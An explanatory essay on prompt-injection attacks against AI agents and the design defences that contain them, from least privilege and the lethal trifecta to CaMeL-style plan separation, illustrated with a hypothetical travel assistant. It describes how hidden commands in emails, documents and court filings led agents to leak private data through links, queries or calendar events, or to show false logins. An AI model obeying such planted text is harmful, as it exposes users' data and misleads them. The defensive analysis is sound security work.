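The security company Tenable (2025) showed that links could leak data from Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker's text arrived through the user's search history, and Gemini's answer could then contain a link that carried saved details such as the user's name and location. Tenable reported the flaw in April 2025, and Google withdrew the vulnerable model.

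Blocking one way to leak data can leave others open. In *The Trifecta*, Tenable's researchers noticed that Gemini no longer displayed images and links in the way that had made leaks easy. They then found that its browsing tool could still leak a user's location and saved information. Tenable reports that Google fixed this flaw too.

Leaks can also be harder for an employer to detect when an agent sends data through the web addresses it visits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent when it had access to a Gmail account and the web. A hidden command in an email made the agent find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's computers, so an employer monitoring only its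 own computers and browsers could miss it. The agent used its tools only to read email and open web pages, so a tool described as "read-only" can still leak data.

A fetching tool can also bring in new commands. The Hacker News describes Reprompt, an attack on Copilot that began when the user clicked a legitimate Microsoft link. Copilot then kept contacting the attacker's server, which could request more information based on what it had already received. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak, ChatGPT leaked data using only addresses from a ready-made list. An agent that is prevented from writing private text into an address can therefore still leak information through its choice of addresses.

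The query channel could leak data because the search provider receives every word of the query. A hidden command could make the agent add a passage from a private document to its next query. To get the passage, an attacker would also have to run the search service or read its records. That seems unlikely with a major search engine but more plausible with an obscure search tool that a developer has added to an agent. Even if the attacker couldn't read the query, the company's private text would have reached another company.

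The display can also trick the user into giving information away. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes how researchers at the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent, an assistant for lawyers, in December 2025. They hid text in a document and asked Vincent for quotations from it. A false login screen then appeared over the chat and sent whatever the user typed to the attacker. The agent needed no private documents, because the user would have supplied the password. Vincent's makers fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

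Some leaks require a tool that a retrieval-only agent lacks. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes a case in which Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which many companies' calendar settings would have let the attacker read. An agent that can search a calendar but not create events could not leak data this way.

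### What would survive on a stricter agent

Replacing Gemini Enterprise or Copilot with an agent that can only retrieve documents and answer questions would not, by itself, have stopped these attacks. Gemini Enterprise can automate whole business processes, but GeminiJack used only its search and its displayed answer. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note, but EchoLeak worked anyway.

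The software that displays the answer makes more difference. Suppose the travel assistant searches only its closed index and shows its answers as plain text. A planted document could still enter the context beside private ones, and the model could still follow its instructions. The model could then give the manager a false approval rule or refuse to answer. It could also write private text into a web address, but the text would leave only if she copied the address into a browser. Most of the EchoLeak and GeminiJack attacks would still work on such an agent, up to the last step, in which the data leaves.

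ShadowLeak would fail at the same step, because this agent cannot open outside addresses.

A lightweight agent may be more vulnerable in the middle of the attack, when the model reads the planted instructions. Copilot ran on GPT-4, according to Ravia, while many of the small open models that Chang and colleagues tested followed such instructions nearly every time. A company that builds its assistant on one of these small models has even more reason to check what the assistant's display will load.

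### Hidden text in court filings

People outside security research have also attempted prompt injection. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found white text on a white page in a petition signed by two lawyers. The hidden text was an instruction for AI systems to respond superficially to the petition and not challenge its documents. According to Mondaq, the court's AI system, Galileu, flagged the text and blocked it before the model processed it. The court fined the lawyers about $16,000, or 10% of the amount in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that their client won anyway because the defendant never responded.

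The court concluded that the lawyers were trying to influence its own system. The instruction would also make sense as an attack on the defendant's lawyers, because their job is to contest the claim and its documents.

In July 2026, a self-represented plaintiff in Connecticut filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text for any AI system to agree with him. The court warned him, but he hid more messages in later filings, and on 6 August the judge barred him from filing electronically. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that the state's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on the case. The judge ruled that the attempt deserved a sanction whether or not it could have worked.

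The news site 404 Media, which covered the case in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. Asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is weak evidence that it resisted the instructions, because it was a single informal test, the judge also denied the motion after reading it on paper, and a model's account of why it gave an answer may be wrong.

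No real attacker is known to have succeeded in any of these cases. EchoLeak and GeminiJack worked, but only researchers are known to have used them, and the people behind the court filings had real motives but failed. We can't tell from the filings how often such attempts succeed, because the public learns only of those that someone discovers. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, warns that a more skilful instruction might escape notice. He thinks opposing lawyers are more likely than judges to run such a document through AI software, and he sees the greatest risk in documents written once a party expects a lawsuit. A legal assistant that only searches case files would read those documents too, and a hidden instruction could make it omit the most important passage.

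## What restricting the agent's privileges prevents

Restricting an agent's privileges rules out some failures completely and has no effect on others. If a legal assistant's only tool is search, a hidden instruction cannot make it email the case files to the other side, but may still make it omit a passage.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of several principles for designing secure systems. The principle's main purpose was to limit the damage when an accident or error happens.

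An injected command cannot use a permission the agent lacks. In the Enron experiment, a planted email made GPT-4o send a phishing link in 84% of runs. If the agent had had no tool for sending email, the command would have failed every time, even when the model tried to obey it. Training, warnings and detectors only make a model less likely to obey, whereas removing a tool prevents the action with any model, including a small one that follows most of the commands it reads.

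The same reasoning shows where the principle stops helping. Write G for the permissions an agent has and N(o) for the permissions that an outcome *o* needs. The agent can cause the outcome only if

N(o) ⊆ G.

A retrieval-only agent can't send an email because it lacks the permission. But it needs the same permissions, to search and to answer, whether it tells an employee that the hotel limit in Lisbon is €400 or €160, so an operator can't prevent the false answer by removing permissions without also losing the true one. Helping with a harmful request also needs only searching and answering, so restricting privileges doesn't fix weakened refusals either.

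### Removing one of three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. If any of the three is missing, the agent cannot pass private data to an attacker, even if the model obeys every command.

This guarantee depends on the developer finding every way data can leave the system, including through links and images in the answer. Willison lists 17 products and features in which the attack worked, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a command until one version gets through.

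What the agent loses depends on which condition the developer removes. An agent without access to private data can't answer questions about the company, and one that can't read untrusted text can't search the web. A retrieval-only agent usually loses the least when the developer removes its ability to send data to outsiders, since it doesn't need that ability to answer its user.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

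- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The third property includes deleting files and making payments, so the rule also limits damage other than theft. A session here means a run that starts with an empty context. If an agent carries text over from an earlier session, it may combine all three properties even though no single session appears to have all three.

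One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant for the public that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. Meta limits the third property in two ways. The user must confirm every booking or payment, and the assistant may open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it composed. The second control fails if an attacker can supply the addresses, as in ZombieAgent, which leaked data by choosing among ready-made ones.

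Once the imaginary company's assistant can search the managers' trip reports, it also has the first two properties, because many employees can edit the other documents it searches. If it shows its answers as plain text and contacts no outside server, it lacks the third property and satisfies the rule without needing anyone's approval.

But Meta states that the rule does not protect against mistakes, invented facts or misinformation in the answer, and it classes misinformation as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That ranking makes sense for an agent that can delete a user's email, but a retrieval-only agent only produces answers, so the rule does not protect against most of what can go wrong with it. Both proposals are based on reasoning rather than experiment, and neither includes a measurement of how much it reduces the agent's usefulness.

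### Separating the plan from the documents

An agent may need access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, all at once. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes designs that limit what untrusted text can do after the agent has read it. Their guiding principle is that such text must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. This includes the agent's answer, which may contain a link that leaks data or may mislead another agent.

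They describe six patterns, which the travel assistant could use as follows:

| Pattern | How the travel assistant would work | What a planted document could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of several fixed pages, and the software shows it to the employee | Nothing to the model, which never reads the pages |
| Plan, then execute | The model writes all its queries before it reads any result | Change the answer |
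| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a number, and ordinary code combines the numbers | Contribute one false number |
| Dual LLM | One model plans the searches without seeing the results, and another reads them but has no tools | Make the reading model return something false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program that searches and calls a reading model | Make the reading model return something false |
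| Context minimisation | The software deletes the employee's request once the model has turned it into a query | Change the answer, because this pattern guards against the user's text |

The action selector gives the strongest protection but can no longer combine facts from several documents. Map-reduce can combine them, within limits. Suppose five documents state a limit for Lisbon, and the reading calls return €160, €160, €160, €130 and €400, the last from a planted document. Code that takes the median returns €160, so the planted figure has no effect. With only two documents, one genuine (€160) and one planted (€400), the median would be €280, which is wrong. RobustRAG works on a similar principle, and its guarantee covered far fewer questions when the answers were free text.

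In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model refers to results only by variable name. It might have the reading model find Lisbon's band and store it as $BAND, and then request a search for "hotel limit" plus $BAND. Ordinary software inserts the actual value just before the search runs. The planning model never receives the retrieved text, so instructions in that text cannot reach it.

#### CaMeL

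The fifth pattern takes this further by having the model write the whole plan as a program. Debenedetti and colleagues used it in CaMeL, a framework published in 2025. For the Lisbon question, the program could look like this:

```
bands = search("travel policy city bands")
band  = read(bands, "Which band is Lisbon in?")
rules = search("hotel limit and approval rule, band " + band)
show(read(rules, "What are the limit and the approval rule?"))
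```

Here "read" calls a model that has no tools. The program exists before any document arrives, so a planted document cannot add a line that searches the managers' trip reports. GeminiJack depended on that kind of extra search. But a planted document can make the second line return "A" instead of "B", and the employee would then hear that the limit is €210. It can also make the last line return anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem in their example of an assistant that emails someone's schedule to his boss, where an injected command can't change the recipient but can rewrite the email.

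CaMeL also tracks where information comes from and where it goes. An operator could use this to keep text from the trip reports out of queries to outside services. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to each defence, rewording a command doesn't help an attacker against CaMeL if the operator has specified its policies correctly. DRIFT, another defence, was easier to defeat because it relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Specifying CaMeL's policies correctly is hard, because any outside service the operator overlooks stays open. Restricting where text may go also doesn't establish whether the text is true.

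#### What the separation costs

CaMeL and two other defences reduced the success rate of *AutoDojo*'s fixed attack to single digits, but the defences that suppressed this attack often made the agents considerably less useful. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Those that control what the agent executes often cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) notes that extra model calls and checks account for part of the expense of such systems in general.

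The published scores may understate the loss for a search agent. Wang and colleagues point out that in most benchmarks the user's request fully specifies the task, so a defence can score well by ignoring whatever the agent reads along the way. They call a task "context-dependent" if the next step depends on what the agent has just read, and searching consists largely of such steps. The program above works because its author already knew about the bands, whereas the travel assistant learned that it needed Lisbon's band only from the result of its first search.

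A fixed program would limit query rewriting in the same way. In Zhao, Wei and colleagues' test, an agent apparently made up for a weak retriever by using words from earlier results in its later queries. A fixed program can't do this unless the model that reads the results also writes the new query, and a planted document could then influence that query.

The separation therefore makes a retrieval-only agent miss some evidence, and it protects the agent's searches but does little to protect its answers. It seems a poor choice for an assistant with a closed index and plain-text answers, because an attacker would gain little from controlling the searches. It seems much better for an agent that searches both private files and the web, because an injected command could move text from one to the other.

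### Designing for a model that an attacker can confuse

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats prompt injection as a risk that developers can contain but may never be able to eliminate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a component, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so ordinary software has to provide the safeguards by limiting what the system can do.

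David C's method is to suppose that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and ask what the worst result would be. An attacker with the travel assistant's tools could search the index with the employee's rights and write the answer she reads. If the company can't accept that, his advice implies that it should not use a language model for this job.

He also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Write R(x) for the documents that person *x* may read. After the assistant has read documents by authors 1 to *n*, it may search only

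R(user) ∩ R(author 1) ∩ … ∩ R(author n).

If the assistant retrieves a team page that any employee can edit while answering a manager's question, it loses access to the restricted trip reports for the rest of that run. An employee who planted a command in the page then cannot use the manager's rights to search the reports. The rule does not erase what the assistant has already read, so if it read the reports first, their text and the command would still be in the same context. A manager whose question concerns both kinds of document may also have to ask it in two parts.

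Guidance from 2026 recommends controls around the model. In May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, called for strict least privilege and for limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC published interim advice on sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tight control of access. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In November, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still described the advice as interim and listed among its controls a network connection that is off by default, tamper-proof logs and a way to stop an agent immediately.

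A retrieval-only agent with a closed index already follows much of this advice. Its task may not be low-risk, though, because that depends on what people do with the answers.

### The travel assistant under seven restrictions

The company can add restrictions to its assistant one at a time. Each has its own cost and leaves a different gap.

A closed index keeps out text from the public as long as no outside content is added to it. EchoLeak worked because Copilot's searches included employees' mailboxes. If the travel company starts indexing emails from hotels, outsiders can plant documents again. The news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an isolated environment with information downloaded in advance the most robust option for particularly high-risk work. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer questions about today's room prices or a new visa rule.

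The next restriction is to search with the asking employee's own permissions. If a developer gave the assistant one account that can read everything, which might be easier, any employee could obtain the restricted trip reports by asking about them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Extracting private knowledge from an index is a well-studied attack, and is the main subject of 16 of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues classified. The software should also check permissions at every search, since a manager may change jobs while an old approval is still active. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

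Removing links and images from the answers blocks the route that EchoLeak and GeminiJack used, but it makes answers harder to check because the employee can't click through to the policy. The company can mostly avoid this problem by having the assistant cite documents only by number. The display then looks up the number and builds the link to the company's own server. The model can't hide private text in an address because it never writes one.

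Refusing outside queries doesn't limit the assistant at first, because it only searches its own index. It becomes a limitation when someone wants to add web search for hotel prices. As a compromise, Meta suggests that the agent search the web first and permanently lose its connection before it opens any internal document. The agent then can't send private text out, but text from the web stays in the context and can still affect the answer.

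A step limit caps the number of tokens an attacker can make the agent waste. With the same token counts as before, a limit of eight calls keeps the worst case to 22,000 tokens, compared with 247,500 for a run of 30 calls. If the limit is too low, the agent will fail to answer difficult questions.

An agent without memory between sessions can't carry a command from a retrieved document into later sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. MINJA, one of the attacks in the survey, planted false memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries. If an assistant shared one memory among all employees, such an attacker wouldn't need permission to edit documents. Without memory, however, employees have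 to repeat their preferences. Removing memory also doesn't remove a planted document from the index, where the next search may find it again.

Separate indexes for approved and editable documents work only if the software chooses the index, because a model that can choose might follow a planted suggestion to search the wrong one. The separation also makes the rule about dropping privileges less restrictive. The assistant can read the approved policy and still search the trip reports, provided that the policy's editors may read the reports too. The drawback is that a new policy rule doesn't reach employees until someone approves it.

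These restrictions don't substitute for one another. Xu and colleagues treat access control and document integrity as separate layers of defence, and a false document can pass every access check. Chu goes further and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof depends on Chu's own division of an agent into seven layers, but the travel assistant illustrates the point, because checking the employee's permissions doesn't show whether the €400 page is true.

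The table shows the effect of all seven restrictions together. A restriction not listed in a row has little or no effect on that row's failure.

| Failure | Effect | Restrictions responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misses a document | Untouched | None | Finding it takes a better query, not fewer permissions, and a low step limit can make this worse |
| An old policy misleads the agent | Reduced | Separate indexes | Old versions leave the approved index, if someone remembers to remove them |
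| The agent misreads a genuine document | Untouched | None | The agent has to be able to read in order to answer |
| An outsider plants a falsehood or command | Prevented | Closed index | Outsiders can't add documents, as long as no outside text flows in |
| A colleague plants a falsehood | Reduced | Separate indexes | It can't affect answers from the approved index but can affect others |
| A colleague's command changes an answer | Reduced | Separate indexes | The same limit applies, but the command can affect any run that retrieves it |
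| A command keeps the agent searching | Reduced | Step limit | The attack still works, but each run has a maximum cost |
| A command lasts beyond one session | Reduced | No memory | The agent forgets it, but the document stays in the index |
| Private text reaches an outside server | Prevented | No links or images, no outside queries | The software gives the text no route out |
| An employee obtains documents she may not read | Prevented | Search under her permissions | The retriever never returns them to her |
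| The agent helps with a harmful request | Reduced | Closed index | Travel documents say little about most dangerous subjects |
| Someone acts on a wrong answer | Untouched | None | The action happens outside the agent |

"Prevented" assumes that the software around the model has no faults, unlike Microsoft's link filter for Copilot.

The entry for harmful requests is correct only because the index covers such a narrow subject. A closed library of chemistry papers would restrict the agent just as much but would not protect against those requests.

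The restrictions fully prevent only access failures, which concern who can add a document, who can read one and where text can go. In the other rows, the agent does something it has permission to do, but does it badly or for the wrong person, so the company could apply all seven restrictions and still have an assistant that is often wrong.

### When someone acts on the answer

An employee can still act on a wrong answer from a retrieval-only agent, even though the agent can't book a hotel itself. If the agent overstates the hotel limit as €400, she may book a room at that price in good faith, and either she or the company will have to pay the difference. The developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT was also harmed by acting on a model's output.

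The danger grows when the reader is a program. Suppose the company connects the assistant to a booking system that approves any room within the limit the assistant reports. The assistant still has one read-only tool, and an audit of its permissions would find nothing new. But anyone who can control its answer can now get a booking approved. If the booking system accepts every answer without checking, the set of permissions that matters is no longer G but

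G ∪ (permissions of the booking system).

In the Enron tests, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 80% of runs when a trusted teammate passed it on, compared with 2% when GPT-4o worked alone. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same danger in an imaginary purchasing department, where other agents gradually come to trust one agent's output and nobody reviews its broad permissions after the first day.

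Restricting the format of the answer helps to some extent. The booking system could accept only a number, as in the map-reduce pattern, and reject anything above €210, the highest limit in the policy. This would stop a planted document from getting a €400 room approved, but the document could still make the agent report Lisbon's limit as €210 instead of €160, because €210 passes both checks.

#### Whether citations and review catch the errors

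A defender of these agents might reply that a wrong answer isn't yet harm, because the assistant can cite its sources and a person can check them before acting. Whether this works depends on how often people check and how many errors a check reveals. If an assistant answers *n* questions, a share *w* of the answers are wrong, people check a share *c* of them, and a check exposes an error with probability *d*, then the number of errors that get through is

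n · w · (1 − c·d).

If an agent answers 500 questions a month and gets 4% of them wrong, it makes 20 errors. If people check one answer in four and can spot half of the errors in the answers they check, they miss 17.5 of the 20 on average. They would still miss 10 if they checked every answer.

There is little evidence for a realistic value of *c*. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its designs can fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Both remarks concern approving an agent's actions rather than reading its citations, and neither includes a measured rate.

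There is better evidence that wrong answers give readers little reason to check them. In Dong and colleagues' tests, misled agents' answers seemed as helpful as any others, and in Yang, Song and colleagues' tests, such answers rarely included a warning. Neither group studied human readers, but someone who checks only suspicious-looking answers would probably miss most of these errors.

The value of *d* depends on the kind of error. A citation exposes a misreading, because the employee can see €160 in the policy and €210 in the answer. It may expose an old policy, if she notices the date. It won't expose a page planted by an attacker, because that page does contain the €400 limit, and opening it will make her more confident. If the agent never found the approval rule, it has nothing to cite, and she would have to notice the omission herself.

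Checking against a separate source works better. Before paying for a room, the company's finance software can look up Lisbon's limit in the approved table and compare it with the booking, without using the assistant's answer. This catches a false limit whether it came from an attacker, an old file or a misreading, and it doesn't depend on a person noticing the error. It works because a hotel limit is a single number that someone has already approved. Most questions people ask a search agent have no approved table to check against.
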